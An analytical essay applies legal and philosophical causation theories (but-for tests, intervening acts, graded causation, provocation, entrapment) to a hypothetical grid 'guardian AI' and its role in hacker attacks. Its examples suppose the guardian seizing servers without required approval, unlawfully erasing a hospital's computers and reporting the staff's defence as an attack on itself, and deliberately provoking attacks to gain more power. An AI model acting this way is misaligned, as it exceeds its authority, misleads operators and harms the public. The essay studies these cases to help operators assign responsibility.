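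If a powerful guardian's conduct is compared with the best action available to it, the guardian will count as a cause of almost every attack it failed to stop, because it usually had some option that would have prevented the attack. Anglo-American law usually does not hold people liable for failing to prevent harm, but it makes exceptions for someone who undertook to help or who created the peril. A guardian responsible for a grid resembles such a person, so its failure to repair the flaw could deserve serious criticism. It would still be clearer to report that the guardian missed a chance to prevent the attack than that its seizure caused the attack.

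Comparing the guardian's action with its usual action can be too lenient. If the guardian always seizes suspicious servers, the comparison replaces one seizure with another and changes nothing, so a harmful habit would never count as a cause.

The best comparison depends on what the operators have to decide. If they are considering taking away the guardian's power to seize servers, they should compare the seizure with what would happen without that power. Human staff would probably respond to the hackers in their own way, so the alternative might not be inaction. If the operators want to know whether a breach of the rules mattered, they should compare what happened with a case that differs only in the breach. The encyclopedia gives the example of a speeding train that arrives just as a tree falls on the track. The train would have missed the tree at a lawful speed, but also at an even higher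 speed, so arguably the accident did not depend on its breaking the speed limit.

Similarly, suppose the guardian seized the servers without the approval it needed, and the seizure led to the attack. If an operator would have approved the seizure immediately, following the approval rule would not have prevented the attack, though the operators would still have reason to enforce the rule.

### Making a difference and taking part

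The but-for test shows whether an action of the guardian made a difference to the danger, compared with a stated alternative. A definition of actual causation shows whether the action contributed to the danger as it actually arose. If a second group was ready, the seizure contributed to the danger that occurred, but a grid-wide danger would have arisen without it.

Operators deciding how to prevent a repeat need both answers. By the but-for test, the gateway is the priority, because separate controls would have averted the grid-wide danger with or without a second group, while a ban on seizures might only have changed who attacked. But operators who rely on that test alone will miss that the guardian's seizures can provoke attacks. Next time there may be no second group, and a seizure could then lead to a danger that would not otherwise have arisen.

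The actual-causation question is also easier to answer in one respect. An investigator who can't find out whether the second group was ready can't say whether the seizure was a but-for cause, but can still say that it was an actual cause under Halpern's definition with the original variables. If there was no second group, the seizure is an actual cause because it is a but-for cause. If there was one, the seizure still qualifies when B is held at 0.

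Both answers still depend on the equation A = S. If the first group had already decided to attack, the seizure was neither a but-for cause nor an actual cause, and only the gateway connects the guardian to the danger. Even if the equation is right, neither test was designed to settle whether the hackers' own decision to attack relieves the guardian of responsibility.

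## Does another agent's decision break the causal chain?

A court hearing the grid case would look beyond the but-for test, because the hackers chose to attack. When harm comes about through someone else's later choice, Anglo-American lawyers call that choice a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act, and say that it breaks the chain of causation. The person who acted first is then not liable, even if the harm would not have happened without their act.

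The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the doctrine with a prison break. A man sets explosives against a prison wall, knowing the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. The guard dies just as the first man foresaw, yet under the standard doctrine the first man did not legally cause the death.

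### Hart and Honoré's theory

The best-known account of the doctrine is *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In the encyclopedia's summary, they start from something like the but-for or NESS test, which leaves countless conditions for any harm. They count only two kinds of condition as causes: free, informed and voluntary human acts, and abnormal coincidences of natural events. The rest are background, like the oxygen in a fire. If a second cause of either kind comes between the first cause and the harm, the first also becomes background.

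Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, explains that for Hart and Honoré a later deliberate act can break the causal chain even when it was natural and probable. On their theory, a guardian AI would not remain a cause of an attack just because it could have predicted the attack.

The encyclopedia also lists the conditions under which courts treat a later act as breaking the causal chain. The later actor must be a responsible person who acts voluntarily, without coercion and with great culpability, which usually means intending the harm. He must also have a motive that the first actor did not supply. The hackers in the grid example fail only this last condition, because they attacked in response to the seizure (S). Their decision therefore would not break the chain between the seizure and the danger, but it might well break the chain between the gateway (G) and the danger,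 since the gateway gave nobody a reason to attack. Under the but-for test, when a second group was ready, the gateway was a cause and the seizure was not, so the two approaches can give opposite results.

(A guardian AI is not a legal person, so a court would ask these questions about the people or company operating it.)

### Foreseeable responses, pressure and duties

*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) reports that English criminal courts often depart from Hart and Honoré's formula. In one case, a man stabbed a woman, who refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. Her refusal was deliberate and informed, but it did not break the causal chain. The article reports that the only question was whether her reaction was foreseeable. In another case, the House of Lords ruled that a drug user who injected himself had made his own free choice, so the man who supplied the drug had not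 caused him to do it. The article suggests that the cases may differ because the stabbing forced the woman to respond in some way, whereas nobody pressed the drug user to inject.

Pressure on a later actor can also keep the causal chain intact when that actor is not the victim. The article mentions a suspect who used another person as a shield while a police officer shot at him, killing that person. The officer's shot was careless enough to create civil liability, but the suspect also remained responsible for the death.

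The people who act under pressure from a guardian are more likely to be its operators or the public than hackers, who can rent new servers if they lose theirs. Suppose a guardian seizes a server and accidentally cuts off a hospital's records, and a nurse working from memory gives the wrong dose. The nurse's mistake would probably not break the causal chain.

Delay makes foreseeability harder to apply. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over a former lover, who was in constant pain long afterwards and obtained euthanasia in Belgium. The Court of Appeal told the trial judge to ask the jury whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm but not of murder. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the question didn't help jurors deal with the man's slow and careful choice. Hackers who plan their response for a year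 would raise a similar problem.

Some people also have a duty to guard against the kind of act that intervenes. In another entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher John Gardner describes a government department that sent young offenders on an outing to the seaside, where they vandalised some yachts. Under tort law, the department was directly responsible. Gardner stresses that the vandalism was predictable, but the department was also in charge of the offenders, unlike a passer-by who could have predicted the same thing. A guardian is in charge of the grid, not the hackers, so the cases differ. If a court extended the reasoning to the guardian, the gateway would count against its operators after all.

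The intervening agent may be an AI system. Gardner notes that the law treats killing someone with a spring-gun or another complex mechanism as direct, and treats acting through a drugged or deceived person the same way if the killer did the drugging or deceiving. A court would probably treat today's AI agents like such mechanisms, because under the doctrine only a responsible person can break the causal chain. On that reasoning, OpenAI would have had little success arguing that its agents decided for themselves to attack Hugging Face.

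### A judgement about responsibility

Not all supporters of the doctrine regard it as a claim about how the world works. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams defended it as a rule for deciding who is responsible. *Novus Actus and Beyond* quotes him as denying that it was "a scientific theory about the universe", since people do study human behaviour as the result of causes. Summers lists the legal philosopher Michael Moore among the critics who object that Hart and Honoré's theory doesn't fit the philosophical concept of causation. If those critics are right, a court that finds the chain broken has made a judgement about responsibility and expressed it as a finding about causes.

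One of Gardner's examples supports them. A burglar breaks into a house, and the police officer who comes to investigate steals the owner's wallet. The officer would not have been there without the burglary, and the law accepts that the burglar contributed to the loss but doesn't hold him responsible for it. Gardner suggests that people bear more of the risk of what others do when they give them a reason to do it than when they merely give them an opportunity, and he says this is surely not a causal distinction.

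He still thinks the doctrine concerns causation, however. It specifies what kind of causal link the law requires, and courts sometimes set the limits of that link by asking who should bear a risk. He also doubts that a human decision must be a causal link like any other just because physics doesn't treat it differently. Historians and lawyers may draw real causal distinctions that physicists don't need.

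This disagreement matters less for a trace than for a trial, because both sides can accept that the first act contributed. If investigators wrote only that the hackers' decision "broke the chain", operators would not learn that a seizure had preceded and prompted the attack. It is better to record the contribution first and argue separately about who should be held responsible.

### Experiments on competing causes

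Hart and Honoré based their theory on their own sense of how people talk about causes. Psychologists have since tested parts of it. Summers describes an experiment that McClure and colleagues published in 2007, using one of Hart and Honoré's examples. In it, someone throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken. As the flames are about to die, a second person, acting independently, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. In other versions, a breeze revives the flames, or lightning starts them.

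Participants rated a person who revived the flames as causally more important than the wind, and a person who started the fire as more important than lightning. This supports the idea that people give special weight to human acts. But Hart and Honoré also claimed that the petrol would displace the cigarette as the cause, and a high rating for the petrol doesn't show that the cigarette's rating was low.

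An experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser provides better evidence that causes compete. In their story, a university receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the statement that the assistant did, although the problem depended equally on both.

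*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) reports a follow-up by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose that used a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version of the story | Professor's rating | Assistant's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only assistants may take pens | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Professors may take them too | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The assistant did the same thing with the same permission in both versions, but the rating rose by about a point when the professor wasn't breaking a rule. In the grid example, people might likewise rate the guardian's seizure lower because the hackers broke the law. The comparison is imperfect because the two people in the story took their pens at about the same time, and neither gave the other a reason to take one.

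### When two causal links don't make a chain

Someone who checks each link in a long trace and concludes that the first event caused the last is assuming that causation is transitive, meaning that if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z. Philosophers disagree about this. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, David Lewis thought that causation is always transitive, while Hitchcock has argued that it is not.

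In an invented variation on the grid example, the hackers have already decided to attack at noon and can do so from either of two servers. The guardian blocks the first, so they attack from the second and endanger the grid. The block caused the attack to come from the second server, and that attack caused the danger. But the block did not cause the danger, because without it the hackers would have attacked from the first server with the same result.

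In a structural causal model, let K be 1 if the guardian blocks the first server, and let V be the number of the server from which the hackers attack, or 0 if they don't attack. Then V = 2 if K = 1, and V = 1 otherwise. The danger D is 1 unless V = 0. Setting K to 0 changes V from 2 to 1 and leaves D at 1. D also stays at 1 if K is set to 0 while V is held at its actual value of 2. The block therefore fails both the but-for test and Halpern's 2015 definition as a cause of the danger, although it passes both as a cause of V = 2, and V = 2 passes both as a cause of the danger.

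The chain fails because the block affected which server the hackers used, while the danger depended on whether they attacked at all. A provenance graph could easily join these two links, since the same attack appears in both. An investigator can avoid this error by checking each step and also working out what the final outcome would have been if the first event had been different. Even philosophers who deny that causation is always transitive accept that the first event in a simple chain caused the last if the last would not have happened without it.

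### Graded causation

People may be reluctant to call a distant event a cause even when the outcome depended on it. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this with what they present as an Irish court case, *Regina v. Faulkner*. Someone carelessly lit a match aboard a ship and set fire to a cask of rum. The ship burned, the insurer Lloyd's lost a great deal of money, and a financially ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, and in their telling the court ruled that the match was not a legal cause of his death.

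Halpern and Hitchcock propose that causation comes in degrees. They use the earlier Halpern-Pearl definition and add a ranking of causes by how normal each one's best "witness" is. A witness is an imagined situation in which the suspected cause is absent and the outcome doesn't happen. "Normal" can mean usual, or in keeping with a law, a moral rule or the way a machine is supposed to work.

Their model of the ship fire treats each unusual circumstance as a variable. The table compares the match with the loss at Lloyd's.

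| Suspected cause of the suicide | Unusual circumstances that its best witness still needs |
|---|---|
| The match | Rum near the match, other flammable material near the rum, insurance with Lloyd's, and the executive's mental instability |
| The loss at Lloyd's | The executive's mental instability |

The witness for the loss is more normal, so the loss ranks higher as a cause than the match, though the match is still a cause. One could object that it is normal for a ship to be insured. The number and strangeness of the circumstances the match needed weaken it as a cause, and the length of the chain matters only so far as it adds to them. If the guardian closed a valve by sending a command through ten routine pieces of software, the ten steps would weaken the link only slightly.

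This ranking depends on which version of the definition is used. The witness for the loss leaves out the rum and the fire, which the earlier version permits. Halpern's 2015 definition does not permit this, so the witness for the loss would instead contain a burned, insured ship but no financial loss. That world is stranger than one in which nobody lit the match, so the ranking would be reversed.

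The two definitions agree on intervening agents, so this case is easier. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Lawyers traditionally treat Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless but not if he was malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that Bob's carelessness would be more normal than Anne's negligence, and that malice would be less normal than either. In Anne's witness, she is not negligent and Bob acts as he did. If he was careless, this witness is fairly normal and Anne ranks above him as a cause. If he was malicious, it includes his malice, so she ranks below him but still counts as a cause, whereas the legal doctrine would exclude her.

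In the grid example with no second group, the attack needed both the seizure and a group willing to commit a crime. If the guardian followed its rules, the group's willingness is more abnormal than the seizure, so it ranks higher as a cause. If the guardian seized the servers without the approval it needed, the seizure moves up in the ranking, even though every event in the chain is the same. Operators could therefore make their guardian look like less of a cause by writing looser rules for it.

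Halpern and Hitchcock accept that norms affect such rankings, but say that people can give reasons for or against the choice of norms, and that the equations remain objective. Lewis disapproved of picking out one cause as "the" cause and called the practice "invidious discrimination". An investigator can satisfy both views by first giving the equations and every cause, and then any ranking and the norms behind it.

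### Agent-specific effects

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of how much of an action's effect went through other agents' decisions, which a ranking by normality doesn't capture. Its main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in an intensive care unit where an AI system suggests treatments and a clinician can override it. Suppose the patient does badly, and would probably have recovered if the AI had suggested a different treatment. That treatment might have been better for the patient, or it might have been no better but led the clinician to step in.

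The method divides events into steps. At each step, every agent observes the current state, such as the patient's condition, and chooses an action. The state, the actions and chance together determine the next state. This is a multi-agent Markov decision process, which Triantafyllou and colleagues write as a structural causal model with a separate "noise" variable for each element of chance. They can then infer the likely values of the noise from what actually happened, and use them to estimate what would have happened to the same patient if an agent had acted differently.

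To find the effect of a different action through certain chosen agents, they compare three worlds:

1. In the alternative world, the first agent takes the different action and everyone responds to it.
2. In the actual world, everything happens as it did.
3. In the mixed world, the first agent takes its actual action. The chosen agents then behave as they would have in the alternative world, and all the other agents behave as they actually did.

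The agent-specific effect is the outcome in the mixed world minus the outcome in the actual world. The first action is the same in both, so any difference comes from the chosen agents' behaviour. If the outcome is uncertain, the calculation uses its probability.

An older technique, path-specific effects, switches off selected arrows in a causal graph. It could isolate the clinician's part by fixing the AI's later suggestions at their actual values and letting the clinician respond to those. But the clinician might have reacted to what the AI would have suggested next, and this calculation leaves out that reaction. The three-world method includes it, because the clinician's behaviour comes from a world in which the AI is also free to respond. Hackers and a guardian would react to each other in the same way, so an investigator who held the guardian's later moves fixed could misjudge what the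 hackers would have done.

### Separating agents from the state of the world

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses these worlds to split an action's total effect into two parts. Here, the chosen agents are all the agents that act later, including the one that took the original action. Y(actual), Y(alternative) and Y(mixed) denote the expected outcome in each world.

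- Total effect = Y(alternative) − Y(actual)
- Effect through all later agents' actions = Y(mixed) − Y(actual)
- Reverse state-specific effect = Y(mixed) − Y(alternative)

By their theorem, the total effect equals the effect through the agents minus the reverse state-specific effect. Y(mixed) appears in both of these effects, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves the total. The state-specific effect is called "reverse" because it starts from the alternative world and restores the original action, while keeping everyone's later behaviour as it was in that world.

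They apply this to a simulated patient whose treatment failed. At step 10 the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of about 0.82. Of this, about 0.374 comes through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards. The other 0.446 or so comes through the change in the patient's state, and appears in the formula as a reverse state-specific effect of about −0.446. Nearly half the benefit of the different treatment would thus have come from different decisions later on. (They also divide the agents' part among individual agents with the Shapley value, a rule for sharing out a joint result.)

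Changing the action while keeping everyone's later behaviour as it was gives one measure of the state's part, but this and the agents' part often don't add up to the total effect. Suppose a guardian takes a single action that both provokes the only hackers and opens the weakness they need. Without the provocation there is no danger, so the effect through the agents is −1. Without the weakness there is also no danger, so the effect through the state is −1. But removing the action can prevent the danger only once, so the total effect is −1, not −2.

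The theorem assigns the whole −1 to the agents and nothing to the state, which avoids counting the danger twice. An equally valid equation could start with the state and assign everything to the weakness. When an action works by both routes together, the split between them is partly a convention, and the same caution applies to the figures of 0.374 and 0.446.

### Noise monotonicity

The calculations also need an assumption about chance, because several structural models can fit the same observations perfectly and still give different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between them by assuming that the noise variables are independent of one another and satisfy a condition called noise monotonicity. Roughly, increasing a noise variable must move its result in the same direction, whatever the circumstances. The condition limits what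 a model can imply about counterfactuals without limiting which patterns of observed behaviour it can produce.

For a group of hackers, the noise might represent how aggressive they are that week. If the choice is whether to attack, noise monotonicity means that a seizure can turn peaceful weeks into attacks or attacks into peaceful weeks, but not both. Real seizures may well do both, by frightening off some hackers who were about to attack and angering others who were not. Triantafyllou and colleagues report that their method gave useful insights in some tests where their assumptions did not hold. Those tests were simulations, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a guardian AI.

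### The grid example in three worlds

The grid example involves no chance, so an investigator can apply the method by hand, using the same equations as before: A = S, B = R and not A, and D = (A or B) and G. Suppose the action in question is the seizure, the second group is ready (R = 1), and the gateway is in place throughout.

| World | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual: the guardian seizes the servers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
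| Alternative: it leaves them alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed: only the first group behaves as in the alternative world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed: only the second group does | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed: both groups do | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total effect of removing the seizure is zero, as in the but-for test, because D is 1 with or without it. The effect through the first group alone is 0 − 1 = −1. This value comes from the same hypothetical situation that made the seizure an actual cause under Halpern's definition, but the new calculation also shows which agent the effect passed through.

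The separate effects, −1 through the first group and 0 through the second, don't add up to the combined effect, which is 0 because the second group's attack would replace the first's. A report that gave only the combined figure would hide the provocation.

If there is no second group, the theorem separates the guardian's two actions cleanly.

| Action removed when R = 0 | Total effect | Effect through later agents | Reverse state-specific effect |
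|---|---|---|---|
| The seizure (S) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The gateway (G) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The but-for test treats these actions alike, but the seizure works only through the hackers' decision, while the gateway works only through the state of the grid. Provocation is only one way to have an effect through another agent. The seizure's figure would still be −1 if the guardian had tricked the hackers into attacking, or if they had attacked in panic, so it doesn't show whether their decision was free enough to legally break the causal chain.

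The result for the gateway depends on the equation A = S, which leaves the gateway out of the hackers' decision. If they had chosen the grid as their target because a single gateway made it easy to attack, G would belong in that equation too, and removing the gateway would also have an effect through their decision.

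## When has the guardian provoked the danger?

The seizure (S) in the grid example contributes to the attack by affecting the hackers' decision, but that alone does not make it a provocation. To call the attack provoked, an investigator has to show that the hackers attacked because of something they knew the guardian had done.

A guardian AI has provoked a danger when another agent chose to create that danger, motivated by what it had learned about one of the guardian's earlier actions. The test is whether the agent would still have made that choice if it had not learned of the action and everything else had been the same.

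The question of provocation does not arise when the guardian creates the danger directly, because nobody else's decision comes in between. Supplying the means is harder to separate from provocation. The thief who copied the guardian's master key would not have broken in without learning that the key existed, so on the test alone, the guardian would have provoked him. Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, a study of people who pick fights, accepts that every new opportunity also gives somebody a new reason to act.

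The investigator must therefore also ask whether the information changed what the agent wanted or only made it look easier to get. The thief already wanted to get in, but the hackers in the grid example did not want to attack until they lost their servers. Some cases will be mixed, such as if the hackers wanted revenge but chose the grid because its single gateway made it an easy target.

A guardian's action can also only make an attack happen sooner. This is worth reporting, but calling it provocation would suggest that the attack would not have happened otherwise.

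### The test in the grid example

The test needs a variable for what the hackers know. Let L be 1 if the first group learns that the guardian seized its servers. The equations L = S and A = L then replace A = S. The investigator leaves S at 1, so the servers are still gone, but sets L to 0 by hand, so the group thinks an ordinary fault took them down.

| Version of the example | Does the first group attack if L = 0? | What the seizure did |
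|---|---|---|
| The original, with A = L | No | It provoked the attack |
| The group had already decided to attack, so A = 1 whatever L is | Yes | It did not provoke the attack |
| The group had decided to attack a month later | Yes, a month later | It brought the attack forward |

The results are the same whether or not a second group is ready, because the test concerns the first group's choice.

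The hackers can also be wrong. If a fault really had taken their servers offline and they blamed the guardian, they would be retaliating for something it had not done, and L would be 1 although S was 0.

In the table, the hackers' behaviour is certain. An investigator of a real attack could at best estimate the probability that they would have held back, which is called the probability of necessity.

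### Aggressors and provocateurs

Criminal law distinguishes provoking a fight from starting one by force. In TalksOnLaw's *Forfeiting the Right to Self-Defense*, Ferzan gives an example of each. If an aggressor tries to punch someone, the victim may use force to stop the punch, and the aggressor can't claim self-defence against the victim's force. In the other example, a provocateur walks into a bar and insults a customer and the customer's mother until the customer attacks. The customer is in the wrong because insults don't entitle him to attack, but the provocateur may still lose the right to fight back.

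A guardian can also be the aggressor. Suppose it unlawfully begins to erase a hospital's computers, and the hospital's staff cut off its access. If the guardian reports this as an attack on itself, it is describing people who were defending themselves against it. A provoked attack is different because the attackers are still in the wrong and the operators still have to stop them.

Provocateurs lose the right of self-defence even when the attack on them is wrongful, which is odd. Ferzan explains that they forfeit this right "for the very simple reason that they start the fight". They know they are risking an attack and have no justification for taking the risk, so they can't complain when the attack comes. They forfeit defence only against the degree of force they foresaw.

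Ferzan's argument concerns people, and nobody appears to have applied it to a guardian AI. She discusses Iago, who taunts Othello into killing the innocent Desdemona, and says that Iago would have a duty to stop the killing if he could. The grid's customers are in Desdemona's position, so the guardian should still help to protect them from a grid failure. But if the guardian knew that an unjustified seizure would probably provoke an attack, it would be in a poor position to cite that attack as grounds for more power to protect itself.

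One objection is that the law does not need a separate kind of forfeiture for provocateurs. Someone who throws a punch forfeits protection only in proportion to the punch, and may still resist if the victim pulls out a gun. But on Ferzan's account, someone who insults another person expecting them to pull out a gun may not resist it, and so has less protection than someone who throws the punch, despite having done less wrong.

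The amount forfeited also depends on what the provocateur happened to predict. This would be especially a problem for an AI system, because a guardian that forecast retaliation accurately would forfeit more than one that made no forecast. Its developers would then have a reason to build guardians that didn't make forecasts.

The alternative is a single rule under which aggressors and provocateurs both lose protection because they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. A provocateur shares that responsibility with the attacker and loses protection in proportion to their contribution. Provocateurs may still defend themselves, but with less force than an innocent victim could use. If this rule were applied to a guardian, an attack it provoked would still be some reason to give it more power, but a weaker reason than an attack it did nothing to cause.

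The single rule seems fairer, but operators have a more practical reason for caution under either account. If seizures provoke attacks, giving the guardian more power to seize servers will probably lead to more attacks. The same attack might still be a good reason to let the guardian replace the single gateway, since that would protect the grid without giving anyone a motive to attack.

According to TalksOnLaw, most US states also let an aggressor regain the right of self-defence by withdrawing in good faith and making the withdrawal clear. A guardian could do something similar by returning the servers and telling their owners. If the hackers still attacked, the seizure would be a less convincing explanation for the attack, though they might still want revenge.

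### Deliberate, careless and unavoidable provocation

In the film *Death Wish*, Charles Bronson's character poses as an easy victim so that muggers will attack him and he can kill them. Each killing, viewed on its own, might look like self-defence. Ferzan argues that the character had no right to set up the attacks, because he was taking over the state's job of dealing with criminals. A guardian would be doing something equivalent if it seized a server in the hope that the owners would attack it and the operators would then expand its powers. The owners' attack would instead be a reason to restrict the guardian.

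A guardian that sets up a decoy server to record anyone who breaks in has not provoked the break-in. Like police who leave out a wallet for a thief to find, it has offered an opportunity without giving anyone a grievance.

A careless guardian acts only to stop an intrusion, but gives too little thought to how people will react. Ferzan's rule covers only those who are aware of the risk. In her view, a person who uses a racial slur without knowing what it means keeps the right to resist an attack. A guardian would meet her condition if its log contained a forecast of retaliation that it had ignored without good reason, but not if it had never considered retaliation. For operators who want to prevent a repeat, a guardian that never considered retaliation needs correcting at least as much as one that ignored its own forecast.

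Sometimes a guardian can't do its job without provoking someone. Ferzan imagines a bully who threatens to shoot a woman if she leaves her house. She is allowed to leave, even though she knows she might have to defend herself. Suppose extortionists warn that they will attack the grid if the guardian repairs a flaw they have been using. The guardian repairs it, and they attack by another route. This passes the test for provocation, because they would not have attacked without learning of the repair. But the guardian did nothing wrong, and a rule that blamed it would let anyone stop its work by threatening violence.

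An investigator should test any claim that a provocation was unavoidable by checking whether the guardian had a less provocative way to do the same job. Blocking the hackers' servers would count as one only if it would have angered the hackers less than the seizure did.

### Entrapment as a working test

Courts already have to decide whether officials provoked some of the crimes they were supposed to prevent. Under the American entrapment doctrine, a defendant can be acquitted if government agents induced a crime he was not already disposed to commit. The leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrells v. United States* (1932).

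In July 1930, when selling alcohol was illegal, a government agent posing as a tourist visited Sorrells at his home in North Carolina. The agent asked for liquor twice without success. Both men had served in the same army division in the First World War, and the conversation turned to the war. The agent then asked again, and Sorrells went out and came back with half a gallon. Three government witnesses said he had a reputation as a rum-runner, but there was no evidence that he had possessed or sold liquor before.

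The trial judge did not let the jury consider entrapment, and Sorrells received an 18-month sentence. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that officers may offer an opportunity to someone who is ready to commit a crime, but may not "implant in the mind of an innocent person the disposition" to commit it. Giving the hackers a gateway differs from giving them a motive in a similar way.

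The justices disagreed about the basis of the defence. The majority mainly considered whether the defendant was "otherwise innocent", which made his predisposition relevant. Justice Roberts thought the defence existed to keep courts from taking part in official misconduct, and that a judge, not a jury, should decide it. *Entrapment*, from the online law library Chan Robles, lists later justices who also favoured a test of government conduct. Under that test, courts ignore the defendant's predisposition and consider whether the agents' methods created a substantial risk that the person they tempted would commit the crime.

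Both tests would be useful for a guardian AI. The hackers' predisposition helps show whether this attack would have happened anyway, which a trace has to establish. The guardian's conduct helps show whether it should keep acting the same way. If the hackers had already decided to attack, the guardian did not provoke them, but its seizure might still have been reckless enough to provoke most other groups.

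### How far back to look

The government may have created a person's disposition to commit a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobson v. United States* (1992) concerned a Nebraska farmer who had ordered two magazines with photographs of nude boys while it was legal to receive them. Congress then made it illegal to receive sexually explicit depictions of children by mail. Two government agencies found his name and began to test whether he would break the new law.

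Government agents wrote to him, posing as five invented organisations and a pen pal. Some of the letters asked about his sexual interests, and others attacked censorship. After 26 months he ordered an illegal magazine, and the government arrested him. When officers searched his house, they found the two earlier magazines and what the government had sent him, but nothing else to suggest he collected such material.

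The Court ruled for Jacobson by five votes to four. The majority accepted that he was predisposed to commit the crime by the time he ordered the magazine. But it held that the prosecution had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that this predisposition was independent of the government's attention. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, would have judged his predisposition from the moment agents first suggested a crime. Jacobson had only two opportunities to order illegal material and took both. She feared that future defendants would blame any earlier contact with the government for their willingness.

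This disagreement matters for the version of the grid example in which the first group had already decided to attack. Suppose the group decided to attack because the guardian had spent the previous two years closing its forums and blocking its accounts. An investigator who looked only at the group's intentions just before the seizure would conclude that the guardian had not provoked the group, but one who went back to their first contact would find that it had.

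A full trace should go back to the first contact, as the majority did, because any of the guardian's earlier actions may have caused the danger. If the operators are only deciding whether to ban seizures, the narrower comparison is the right one.

The majority in *Jacobson* gave little weight to a general inclination that a person could act on legally as well as illegally. Angry posts about the guardian before the first contact would likewise show that the hackers disliked it, but not that they were planning an attack. Aziz (2023), who compiled a database of 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims between 2001 and 2021, objects to a similar inference. She reports that defendants' earlier social media posts have been used in court as evidence of predisposition, even when an informant or undercover agent developed and led the plot.

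Evidence of the same conduct before the contact is much stronger. In *United States v. Russell* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an entrapment defence from a man who had helped make an illegal drug before and after an undercover agent's visits. For the hackers, the equivalent would be software for attacking the grid they had written before the guardian first contacted them.

Entrapment law is only a partial guide, because it deals with agents who induce a crime on purpose, and a guardian can provoke an attack without wanting one. The defence also exists to protect the accused, but hackers who attack a real grid would remain guilty even if the guardian had provoked them. Operators could still borrow the law's burden of proof by requiring evidence that an attack had an independent origin before giving the guardian more power in response. "Beyond reasonable doubt" would be too demanding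 a standard for this, since the decision is about preventing future harm.

### Entrapment claims in terrorism cases

Stings in US terrorism investigations since 2001 show how hard these tests are to apply. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015) listed indicators of entrapment and looked for them in terrorism prosecutions. They built two new databases because they thought the existing ones were out of date and either left out relevant cases or included irrelevant ones.

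Norris (2019) later wrote that quantitative research had found numerous indicators of entrapment in dozens of cases. Yet the defence had usually failed in court and had influenced only a few acquittals. *How Entrapment Still Matters* (Norris, 2020) reports that entrapment claims also contributed to hung juries and unexpectedly light sentences, and that prosecutors sometimes dropped charges to avoid a successful defence at a retrial.

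Indicators are only warning signs, so a defendant whose case has many of them might have got into trouble anyway. The databases also cover only prosecutions. They would seldom include people who turned an informant down, so they can't be used to measure how often the same approach failed. But the low success rate in court does not prove that the indicators were wrong, because a jury may be unwilling to acquit someone who agreed to a bombing, regardless of who first suggested it.

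Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk propose that courts base the entrapment defence on how likely the defendant realistically was to commit an offence without government prompting. This differs from asking about predisposition, because a person may be willing to bomb a building but not know how to make a bomb. Their test also suits a trace better, since a guardian may give people the means as well as the motive. An investigator should still report means and motive separately, because the operators would need different measures to prevent each.

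### Who was retaliating?

An investigator without evidence of what people intended might try to infer provocation from the order of events. If attacks regularly follow seizures, the seizures seem to have provoked them. Research on Israeli and Palestinian violence has applied this reasoning to far more data than any single trace would have, and its results still conflict.

Jaeger and Paserman (2008), in *The Cycle of Violence?*, studied the number of people killed each day between September 2000 and January 2005, during the Palestinian uprising called the Second Intifada. They estimated how each side's violence depended on the other's earlier violence, using a test called Granger causality. The test checks whether a series can be predicted better from its own past and another series' past together than from its own past alone.

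*The Cycle of Violence?* finds that Palestinian violence helped to predict later Israeli violence, but not the reverse. The result held when the model used different lengths of past data and when the data were grouped into longer periods. The paper concludes that there was no evidence of a predictable "tit-for-tat" cycle.

In *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2010) reached a different conclusion with more data. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, they covered 2000 to 2008, when 4,874 Palestinians and 1,062 Israelis died, and included Palestinian rocket attacks. They used vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the recent past of all the series.

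Like Jaeger and Paserman, they found that Israelis killed more Palestinians after Palestinians killed Israelis. But they also found that Palestinians fired more rockets after Israelis killed Palestinians. Palestinians also became more likely to kill Israelis, though the number killed did not rise. Rockets often kill nobody, so a study that counts only deaths can miss this form of retaliation. A guardian's operators could miss retaliation in the same way if they counted only successful attacks on the grid.

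A published critique by Golan and colleagues questioned the statistics. One issue in the exchange was whether the general level of violence had changed over the period. If a political crisis raises violence on both sides for some months, each side's past violence can help predict the other's even if neither is retaliating. In their *Reply to Golan et al*, Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher answer that their model allowed for a different level in each year. They chose calendar years because selecting political events would have been arbitrary. They maintain that a renewed analysis confirms retaliation by both sides. Yearly levels are a sensible precaution, but they can't account for changes within a year.

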